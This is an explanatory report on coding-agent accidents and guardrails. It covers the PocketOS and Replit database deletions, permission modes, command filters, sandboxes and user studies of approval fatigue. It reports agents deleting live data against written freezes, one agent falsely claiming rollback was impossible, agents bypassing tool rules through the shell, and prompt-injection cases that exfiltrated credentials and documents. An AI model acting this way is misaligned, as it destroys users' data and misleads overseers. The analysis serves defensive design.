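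Railway recovered the data, according to a post by Crane on 27 April that Tom's Hardware quotes in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab also says that the customer got everything back. By his account, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the deletion was hard to recover but not irreversible, because PocketOS got its data back but needed Railway's help, and its customers lost a weekend.

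Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway's API, which other programs use, deleted volumes immediately and permanently. Some command-line tools make a similar compromise by asking people, but not scripts, to confirm a command. This is reasonable for scripts, which do the same thing every time and which someone has usually tested. An agent has the same access as a script but is less predictable. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

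### Who contributed what

| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Changed the database during a freeze, then made a false claim about recovery | Chose deletion as the fix for a login problem and guessed that it would affect only staging |
| **Harness** | Let an agent working in development alter live data | Ran the deletion request |
| **Provider's interface** | Kept development and live databases insufficiently separate, but had a working rollback | Gave the token more power than its purpose required, and the API no undo |
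| **User** | Relied on a written freeze to protect live data | Left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and had no recent backup outside Railway |

Replit supplied both the harness and the hosting, so its two rows describe one company's choices. In the PocketOS case, three companies and a customer each controlled part of the system, and none of them was well placed to see all of it. Crane's post doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to run commands without asking, which would affect how much the harness is to blame.

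Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that users could limit a token to one workspace or project, but he conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. On either account, a sensible user could create a token for a trivial purpose without realising it was dangerous.

The model's decision to delete was the strangest step, but several other causes were easier to fix, and fixing them didn't depend on the model making better decisions. Railway would have refused the same request if the token had covered only domains. If deletions had been delayed, Crane could have reversed this one himself within minutes. In Replit's case, an agent without access to the live database could have destroyed only test data.

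Crane expected people to say he should have used a better model, and pointed out that he was using Anthropic's flagship. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security site, describes a similar accident three months later with a newer model. Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. These accidents show that using the latest model wasn't enough to prevent data loss, but they can't show that better models don't help, because nobody reports the cases where a model avoids a bad deletion.

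Both agents also wrote explanations of what they had done. Crane took his agent's "confession" as an admission on the record, but such explanations are weak evidence about the cause. As Live Science notes, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation, and agents can be sycophantic. An upset user who demands an explanation is likely to get an apology. The Replit agent that claimed to have panicked had also claimed, wrongly, that rollback was impossible. The request an agent sent and the rights attached to its token are much better evidence, because people can check them without asking the agent.

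### Why "change nothing" is not a limit

Written rules prohibited what both agents did, or something close to it. Like any instruction to a model, Lemkin's freeze could influence the next tool call but not block it. The model was also working from the task, the earlier results and the empty queries. The harness would run any database command the agent had access to.

If the agent's database account has read-only rights, the database will reject any deletion the agent requests, whatever the reason. The user doesn't have to predict whether the model will follow the freeze, given everything else it has read.

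Zhong and colleagues found unfollowed instructions in 56 of their reports. In 38, the model had the instruction but didn't follow it, and one agent wrote that when it focuses on a problem it will "skip the step of checking the rules". In 28, the instruction was no longer in the text the model received. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so harnesses condense long sessions and can drop rules given earlier. The user can still scroll up and see the rule, and may reasonably think it still applies. A model that follows instructions more reliably wouldn't solve this, because it wouldn't receive the rule either.

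In another 21 reports, the model followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file, web page or other material the agent was reading. A model cannot reliably distinguish these from the user's own instructions.

A rule's wording also matters. The rule that Crane's agent quoted in its explanation forbade destructive *git* commands unless the user asked for them, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. A person would see at once that the rule's purpose covers the deletion. The agent applied the rule that way too, but only when explaining the deletion afterward. Enforcing the rule as written wouldn't have prevented the deletion, because a filter that blocked every destructive git command would have let the request to Railway through.

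Limits in software can also be faulty. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to stop the agent from acting until the user approves. Engineers can reproduce, fix and test for a bug of that kind, but they have no equivalent repair for an instruction that a model follows most of the time.

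Instructions are still worth writing. They can express things that no permission system can, such as "keep the error messages friendly", and they may well prevent far more bad actions than they fail to prevent, although a collection of failures can't show that. But they are a poor way to protect anything the user must not lose. Read-only access would have hardly inconvenienced Lemkin during the freeze, since he wanted no changes at all. The choice is harder in ordinary work, when the agent needs to change some things and the user can't list in advance which ones.

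## Permission rules, modes and sandboxes

Security engineers try to follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the rights its task requires. A read-only database account follows this principle, as would a Railway token that covered only web domains.

The principle of least privilege is hard to apply to a coding agent because it's hard to know in advance what access a task will need. Fixing a failing test may take one edit, or it may also take a new library and a database restart. Harnesses approximate least privilege with rules on their own tools, filters on shell commands and limits that the operating system enforces. Zhong and colleagues found that failures of these guardrails contributed to the file misuse in 147 of their 290 reports.

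### The path of a tool call

An agent can access files through the harness's built-in tools for reading, editing and searching. The harness carries out these operations itself, so it can check the requested path against a rule. If a rule forbids reading `secrets.txt`, the harness blocks the read.

An agent can also use the shell. The harness then passes a line of text to another program and isn't involved in running it, so the rule on `secrets.txt` doesn't apply. This gap contributed to 77 of the reports. The agent may not have been trying to evade the rule, since a model that gets an error from one tool will often try another, as a programmer would. Removing the shell would close the gap, but agents need it to run compilers, tests and everything else the built-in tools don't cover.

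Most harnesses therefore filter shell commands. A filter compares the text of each command with a list of patterns and, depending on which pattern matches, allows the command, blocks it or refers it to the user. If the command goes ahead, it may run inside a sandbox.

When no rule matches, the outcome depends on the harness's current mode. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes six modes. Suppose the agent tries to run a shell command that deletes `results/old.txt`, an ordinary project file, and no rule covers the command.

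| Mode | What happens to the deletion |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude Code asks the user |
| Accept edits | It runs, because the file is inside the project folder |
| Plan | The agent is supposed to propose it and wait until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | An automated reviewer approves or blocks it |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses it without asking |
| Bypass | It runs |

Deny rules, which block whatever matches them, work in every mode, including bypass. "Don't ask" mode comes closest to least privilege, because an action that would normally need approval fails unless someone has allowed it beforehand. That suits an automated job that runs the same few commands every night, but it would keep stopping the agent in open-ended work.

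Claude Code's plan mode blocks edits in some sessions but not in others. If the user starts a terminal session with bypass mode available, Claude Code still tells the model to plan without editing, but any edit the model attempts will run. In that session, plan mode is only an instruction, much like Lemkin's freeze.

### Why filters on command text are weak

A filter checks commands, but the user cares about their effects, which can vary for a single command and be the same for many. For example, any program with the necessary rights can delete a file through the operating system, and it can be written in any general-purpose programming language. A list of forbidden commands therefore covers only the ones that somebody thought of.

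One command can also have many effects. A rule that allows `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, allows whatever the project's test script happens to contain that day. Zhong and colleagues count 52 reports in which a filter failed because it judged the text instead of the effect. (These counts overlap.)

Adding rules doesn't remove this limit. The filter in GitHub Copilot for the VS Code editor had 122 default rules and 5,600 lines of code when the researchers examined it. More capable models may make the problem worse. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that they make fewer errors but are better at finding routes that no written restriction covers.

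Filters are more useful against accidents, because an agent that gets a path wrong by mistake isn't trying to get around the filter. Claude Code checks deletion commands for especially dangerous targets, such as the user's home folder or the top level of the disk. It flags `rm -rf "$TARGET"/*`, which can wipe the disk when TARGET is empty. Allow rules can't approve a deletion that this check flags, and by default the user still gets a prompt even in bypass mode.

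Anthropic's documentation says that the check can miss commands and is no substitute for an operating-system control. The company has also added a setting, with "even more dangerously" in its name, that turns off the prompt in bypass mode.

### Why sandboxes are too tight and too loose

A sandbox restricts what a command can access, regardless of how the command is worded. The operating system blocks access to anything outside the sandbox, both for the command and for any programs it starts.

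Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that lets shell commands change files only in the project folder. The commands can reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each destination against an approved list. Both limits are necessary because an agent with free network access could send out any file it can read, and an agent with free access to files could tamper with the sandbox.

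Anthropic, the vendor, reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in use by its own staff. This is good evidence that sandboxing is convenient, but little evidence of how much harm it prevented, because the figure doesn't measure accidents.

A better argument for sandboxes comes from a security exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and the agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking whether the action matched the user's wishes gave no grounds for blocking it, because the user had supplied the instruction. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach or blocked the outside address would have stopped the transfer regardless of who gave the instruction.

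Sandboxes still caused trouble in 41 of Zhong and colleagues' reports. Some were too strict and blocked test suites, project builds or access to the graphics processor. Harnesses often offer to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. A user who sees this offer many times a day may well turn the sandbox off.

Sandboxes can also be too loose, because the agent can still delete the project it is working on and misuse any password the task needs.

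The approved list of network addresses has a similar weakness. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on the list. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload the user's documents to someone else's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as designed, and it allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving an address gives the agent access to every function available there, and it now rejects requests that don't carry the session's credentials.

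A sandbox is also hard to change while it is running. Some of the Linux mechanisms that harnesses use fix the visible folders when the sandbox starts, and another lets a running program give up rights but never regain them. If the agent later needs another folder, the user has to change the settings and start the work again.

Zhong and colleagues propose putting the rules in the file system, so that they apply to files rather than commands. Their system, YoloFS, pauses when a program tries to open a file that no rule covers, and prompts the user about that file by name. This avoids the weakness of text filters, because it doesn't matter which command tries to open the file. But it protects only files, and the deletion at PocketOS was a request to another company's server. The only rule about local files that might have prevented it is one that kept the agent from reading the token.

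### Defaults in six harnesses

Zhong and colleagues compared the default permissions of six harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode. The columns on files describe only the built-in tools.

| Harness | Changing project files | Files outside the project | Default filter rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask | About 150 | Off until the user enables it |
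| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask to read, refuse to write | 120 | On, with an offer to rerun outside |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Refuse | 75 | Off until the user enables it |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with an offer to rerun outside |
| Copilot in VS Code | Ask | Refuse | 122 | Off until the user enables it |

Codex and Cursor let the agent edit the project freely and rely on a sandbox for shell commands. Claude Code, Gemini and Copilot rely on asking for permission and leave sandboxing to the user. OpenCode allows edits and has no sandbox, so it depends heavily on its filter of ten rules.

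Such a table goes out of date quickly, as Claude Code's documentation shows. From version 2.1.283, new sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode, so most edits to project files run without a prompt and the automated reviewer decides on most shell commands. From version 2.1.302, sessions started by scripts with no person present default to the stricter manual mode, and anything that needs approval fails unless a rule or program grants it.

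Neither a strict nor a generous default suits every task. Zhong and colleagues attribute some of the harm in 130 reports to fixed policies. Agents with free access to the project overwrote credential files, changed the editor's security settings and discarded work that nobody had saved to Git. Strict settings caused harm indirectly. For example, one Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

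### How users widen permissions

Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent had allowed every command. Another 43% had allowed an interpreter, a program such as Python that runs whatever code it receives. Anthropic considers such a rule practically equivalent to allowing everything, because an agent can do almost anything in Python that it can do in the shell.

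The company doesn't say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with an allow rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent broad permissions; otherwise, roughly a quarter of all users did. Either share is high for a feature meant for narrow exceptions.

Interpreter rules are understandable because agents often write short scripts that they run only once. A rule that allows only the exact command avoids one permission prompt, while a rule that allows anything starting with `python` avoids them all. Whoever writes the broader rule may be thinking of the harmless scripts they have already approved, but it also allows every future script.

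The option to stop being asked can also give a tool broad permission, with less thought from the user. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex permission prompt that appeared after a user asked to replace one word in one file. The prompt included an option to stop all further questions about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place.

According to Anthropic, 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure groups users who clicked carelessly once with users who gave up checks altogether. Anthropic also reports a clearer figure, that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. It recommends that mode only for isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines, but the published figures don't show how many of those sessions were isolated. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of file misuse.

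Anthropic published these numbers to justify making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to make manual permissions look bad. Auto mode suspends allow rules that cover interpreters or the whole shell, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in effect.

Other people can loosen a user's permissions too, because a project can include its own settings. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, an attacker put a command in a project's settings file, and Claude Code ran it on startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading those settings, and it ignores project settings that would turn on auto or bypass mode.

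### Constant prompts or an invisible reviewer

Researchers have proposed many alternatives. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions. It identifies three aims: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. Each system pursued at least one aim, but none fully achieved all three.

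A permission rule in plain English is easy to write, but a model usually has to interpret it, and may do so differently next time. A formal rule avoids this, but someone has to learn the notation. Some systems work out the rules themselves. MiniScope, for example, treats least privilege as an optimisation problem and calculates the smallest set of privileges that a task needs. Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it.

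Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in both its chat and agent modes. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, gave them no way to set permissions and opened Gmail without asking.

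Claude had a "Needs approval" setting, but the chatbot sometimes treated a request as implied approval. In one test it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Codex disclosed its automated reviewer more clearly and left it off by default, but users had to apply it to every tool in a session or none.

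Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents often force users to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely see or control. The researchers could not inspect the software's internals. Companies also change these products often, so some findings may already be out of date.

### What happened when users wrote the rules

Standing rules seem to avoid that choice, since the user decides once and the software applies the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands.

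The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. Eleven were needed to do what the person had asked. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

One group of 34 people approved or refused each action. For another 44, a model let through the actions it judged safe and referred the rest, including all seven overreach actions, to the person. The remaining 35 began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

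| Group | Overreach blocked | Average number of prompts | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18 | 40.3% |
| Model reviewed first | 53.9% | 10 | 46.1% |
| Wrote their own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who had to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

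The rules had little effect because most of them left the decision to a prompt. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically. The problem was clearest in the private-data category, where a "never" rule would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

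It is less clear why this group approved so much more when asked. People who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so the prompts went to people who may already have been more permissive. That can't explain the whole result, because the figures for overreach blocked include everyone. Perhaps people who write rules assume that any request still reaching them has already passed a check. Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons, so this is a guess.

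Yan defined "overreach" by the assigned task, not by what each participant wanted. Everyone in the rules group who saw a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved it, and some may have been glad of the offer. But participants had answered questions about similar actions beforehand, and they approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had said the assistant should never take.

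Having fewer prompts didn't clearly save time either. Including the time spent writing rules, this group averaged 129 seconds on decisions, compared with 142 for the people who approved everything, and the difference could easily be chance. The saving might grow over weeks of use, since people write the rules only once. All three groups felt highly in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much they had blocked.

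The experiment covered one imaginary day, with no real money or data at stake, and used four very broad categories. Narrower rules might have produced fewer "ask" answers. Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar among the 94 people assigned at random.

Rules about consequences also have a technical weakness, because software has to work out which tools spend money or delete things. Separately from the experiment, Yan built a model-based classifier to do this and used it to simulate "never" rules. The simulated rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%.

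### Learning rules from past approvals

If people won't commit to rules in advance, software could infer the rules from what they approve. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that does this. Users can still set hard limits, such as "never write to this folder", that approvals cannot override. For everything else, Hedwig combines 13 features of a proposed action into a score between 0 and 1. The features include the size of the change, its blast radius, and the user's earlier approvals and denials of similar actions.

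In the published demonstration, Hedwig ran actions scoring above 0.90 silently, ran those between 0.20 and 0.90 but listed them in a summary, and stopped to ask only about those below 0.20. After each decision, it adjusts the weight of each feature, so five approvals for one file make it less likely to ask about that file again, and denials make it more likely.

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks. They gave Hedwig a made-up history of a cautious developer's decisions, and gave Claude Code written instructions describing the same preferences. A third model judged that four of the eleven changes needed the developer's approval. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code asked about two. With a permissive developer's history, Hedwig asked four times when no question was necessary, and Claude Code didn't ask at all. This was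 a single run with invented users, so it shows that the mechanism works but not that Hedwig learns what real people want.

The main objection to learning permissions from users' approvals is that an approval may not express a preference. Users who see too many prompts stop reading them, and the system will then treat their inattention as trust and ask less often about actions that nobody was checking.

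An approval rate alone can't distinguish a careful user with a well-behaved agent from a tired one. Hedwig infers that users want fewer check-ins when they have approved at least 90% of past decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so by this standard the average user wants fewer check-ins. The comparison is loose, because Hedwig's decisions concern changes to code, while many of Claude Code's prompts are for harmless commands that deserve approval.

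Hedwig also records how carefully the developer reviews a change, which might help to tell them apart, but the researchers haven't tested it with real users. The prototype doesn't yet account for whether the user could reverse a change, so approvals of easily reversed edits could make it more permissive about edits that are hard to undo.

Yan suggests a more cautious version, in which the software detects a pattern, such as repeated approval of messages to one person, and proposes a narrow rule for the user to confirm. This replaces many quick decisions with one that the user may take more seriously. Denials are also safer to learn from than approvals, since few people refuse an action out of habit. But a system that learned only from denials would ask more and more questions, and users turned to bypass mode because they were asked too many.

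## Confirmation prompts and the loss of attention

When no rule determines whether an action may run, most harnesses ask the user. A permission prompt is easy to build and leaves the final decision to a person, but it protects only users who read it. Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when users see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### How approving becomes automatic

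The underlying process is habituation, which *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues) defines as a "decreased response to repeated stimulation". According to the theory used in the paper, a person who sees a dialog for the first time forms a mental model of it. When a similar dialog appears, the brain automatically compares it with the model. If the two match, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the new dialog.

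Permission prompts encourage this because they look alike. A harness usually draws the same box with the same buttons around every command, and the part that matters is a line or two of text inside it. Suppose a user approves forty requests to list a folder, run the tests or read a log file, and each time the work continues and nothing bad happens. By the forty-first request, pressing the key is just part of getting the agent to continue. If that request would delete a database, the user may approve it without making any decision about the database, a mistake Norman would call a capture error.

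In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used brain scans to observe habituation to warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply after only the second exposure to a warning and fell further with later ones. The researchers scanned 25 people, who each viewed 560 images, according to the Techworks article *MRI shows our brain shuts down when we see security warnings*. The sample was small, and people don't normally encounter warnings this way. In another imaging study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found a similar decline for pictures of ordinary software, but a steeper one for security warnings. They concluded that users habituate because of how the brain works, not because they are lazy or careless.

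Less brain activity doesn't prove that someone will miss a danger, since people may need less effort to recognise a familiar picture. Vance and colleagues review two online experiments that are closer to the problem with permission prompts. In the first, people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its message changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In the second, showing the dialog more often cut the proportion who noticed immediately to about a third.

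Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains over a five-day working week and found that their attention to warnings partly recovered after a night away from them, but still declined over the week.

Changing a warning's appearance helps more. The same researchers ran a field experiment in which people installed phone apps and saw warnings about risky permissions, such as permission to record from the microphone at any time. BYU Marriott's *Paying Attention to Notifications*, an article from the researchers' own business school, reports that people who always saw the same design heeded 55% of warnings at the end of 15 days, while those who saw varying designs heeded 76%. Even when a new colour or animation draws the eye to the box, the user still has to read and understand the command inside it.

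People often don't understand what they are approving. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. Only 3% of the people they surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean.

Some inattention is also reasonable, given the odds. If one prompt in 500 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read, a user spends about 83 minutes reading for every dangerous one they find. That time is well spent if the danger is to a company's only database, but not if it is to a scratch folder. Users can't read only the dangerous prompts, because they have to read a prompt to find out whether it is dangerous.

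### Warnings that people obeyed

Some warnings do work. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used Firefox and Chrome data to measure how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in everyday browsing. Akhawe had been an intern at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Felt worked at Google, so this was also partly a study by vendors of their own products.

The browsers warned about sites that install malicious software, phishing sites that impersonate others to steal passwords, and sites with a faulty certificate, the file a site uses to prove its identity. The table gives the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site.

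| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed five of the six warnings. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, whereas certificate warnings often appeared because a harmless site's certificate was badly set up. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false warning. People may have learned which warnings to believe, though the warnings also differed in wording, appearance and the danger they described.

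Repeated warnings probably contributed to Chrome's poor result. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site's certificate, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Chrome also blocked some important sites outright when they had certificate problems, so users never saw warnings they would probably have obeyed. The researchers estimated that this blocking could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers.

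Chrome users dismissed the warning for the most common certificate error more often and faster than other certificate warnings. Certificates from unrecognised issuers caused 56% of the warnings, and people dismissed 82% of these, about half the time within 1.7 seconds. Warnings about expired certificates were rarer, and people dismissed 57% of them and took longer to do it.

Requiring more clicks did little to stop people from dismissing warnings. Chrome required two clicks to dismiss a malware warning and Firefox required one, yet Chrome's users dismissed them more often. Firefox required three clicks to accept a faulty certificate, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see a warning, and that further clicks rarely change their decision.

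Technical skill didn't reliably protect people either, which is relevant to coding agents because many of their users are programmers. People running Firefox on Linux, a system popular with programmers, dismissed 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% on Windows. The pattern was reversed for Chrome's malware warnings.

Researchers later found that making the safe choice more prominent got many more people to take a browser's advice. Few of those people understood the danger, according to eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings*. This approach is hard to copy in a permission prompt. A browser that detects a phishing site can recommend the safe choice and so protect people who don't understand the warning. A harness usually shows a prompt because it can't determine whether the user wants the action, and the right answer is nearly always yes.

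### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for its quantity, measured in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field. Each unit was worth almost $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

This was a slip, and the trader did check for one. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader looked at a field that normally showed the basket's value, calculated by multiplying the quantity by the index price. The price feed was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which the trader took for the number they expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

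A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Britain's other main financial regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, counted 65 hard blocks among them (*Final Notice*, 2024). Traders couldn't override a hard block, but they could override all the other warnings with one button, without scrolling through the list. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom, and it didn't show the total because of the missing price data.

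The trader overrode the warnings. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders, and a second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", appeared for the rest. The trader clicked OK even though this one showed the correct total, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended to sell.

A confirmation should work best in a case like this, where the trader had an exact figure in mind and the screen showed a different one. Habituation may explain the click. But the trader had also just seen a reassuring 58 million, and someone who believes they have already checked an order has less reason to read the next box. As with the browser warnings, a second request for confirmation came after the person had decided.

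An algorithm began selling the shares in small portions, and other controls suspended most of the orders. The trader noticed the error and cancelled what remained about 14 minutes after placing the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and the error cost it $48 million. The two regulators fined the firm almost £62 million in total, partly for weaknesses in its controls that went back years.

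The FCA called the pop-up poorly designed, and the PRA wrote that traders could easily click through it. Both regulators gave more weight to the lack of a hard block on a basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013, and in 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have stopped the entire order, even if nobody read the warnings. Citigroup added the block there eleven days after the incident.

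The trader was using a graphical program with labelled fields, so the problem isn't limited to typed commands. A coding agent can recreate it by joining ten shell commands into one line and requesting a single approval, which the user can give after reading only the first command.

### What an approval rate can't show

Anthropic reported in its engineering article on auto mode that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts. Its second figure, from August 2026, was 97%. The company doesn't explain the difference, which could reflect less careful users, a better agent or a change in which actions trigger a prompt.

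Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex. Many users may do so, but the rate alone is not evidence of it.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, and the user ought to refuse 30 of them. A perfectly attentive user would approve 97%, but so would a user who reads nothing and presses refuse by accident 3% of the time. If only five requests deserved refusal, the perfect user would approve 99.5%, and a rate of 97% would mean that people were refusing too many.

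Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which shows that they don't approve everything. But a user may reject a sound plan just to have it adjusted, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how carefully users read commands.

To measure attention, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous and how many of them people refused. Real sessions rarely provide this information because dangerous requests are rare and nobody labels them in advance, but researchers can plant some instead.

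### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic did this in an experiment it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's automated reviewer.

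The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
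| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human check alone stopped 13.6% of the commands. The reviewer alone would have stopped 89.0%, and both together would have stopped 89.6%, or 943 commands. Adding the human check to the reviewer would therefore have stopped only 0.6 percentage points more, and it required every tester to answer every prompt.

Two checks are most useful together when they miss different things, but the testers and the reviewer largely missed the same dangerous commands. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's decisions, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught six, so 110 would have run even with both checks in place. Perhaps some commands were hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

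Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits the research on habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it decided when the command would appear. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were mostly those who approved everything quickly, some of the decline would come from that difference between testers rather than from fatigue.

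Fatigue during the session also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands near the start. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts. Kirwan and colleagues, in *Using fMRI to Measure Stimulus Generalization of Software Notification to Security Warnings*, discuss how habituation to frequent notifications may carry over to rare security warnings. Another possible explanation is that some testers didn't understand the commands. Anthropic calls them professional testers but doesn't say how much programming experience they had.

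They also had nothing to lose, since the code belonged to someone else. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a browser warning because they felt safe in the lab or wanted to finish the task. In another, participants saw a certificate warning while logging in to a bank's website. Overall, 53% continued, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. If having something at stake makes a similar difference with agents, developers working on their own code would catch more than 13.6%, but the difference would have to be far larger for them to catch close to 89%.

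The choice of commands probably favoured the reviewer. Anthropic designed the reviewer to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and a clearly dangerous command is likely to be one of these. The reviewer might do much worse with an ordinary-looking command that is wrong for the task, such as one that deletes a folder only the user knows is important. People might do better, although the build commands with hidden damage suggest that many such commands would get past both people and the reviewer.

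The detection rate is also an incomplete measure of a reviewer's performance, since a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's account of the experiment leaves out how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked or the testers refused. Anthropic was also testing its own product, in support of a decision to make it the default.

Human review did better in Yan's experiment, which had no connection to Anthropic's product. People who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of overreach, even though they too had nothing real at stake. But more than a third of their prompts were for overreach, and the actions were everyday ones instead of shell commands. Either difference could have helped them. Together, the two studies suggest that the share of bad actions people catch depends heavily on how often they have to refuse one and whether they can understand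 the prompt.

That makes the gain of 0.6 points a poor estimate of what people would add if the software asked them much less often. They might pay more attention to each prompt. Yan's results give only weak grounds for expecting this, because the groups that saw fewer prompts didn't refuse a larger share of the overreach they were asked about.

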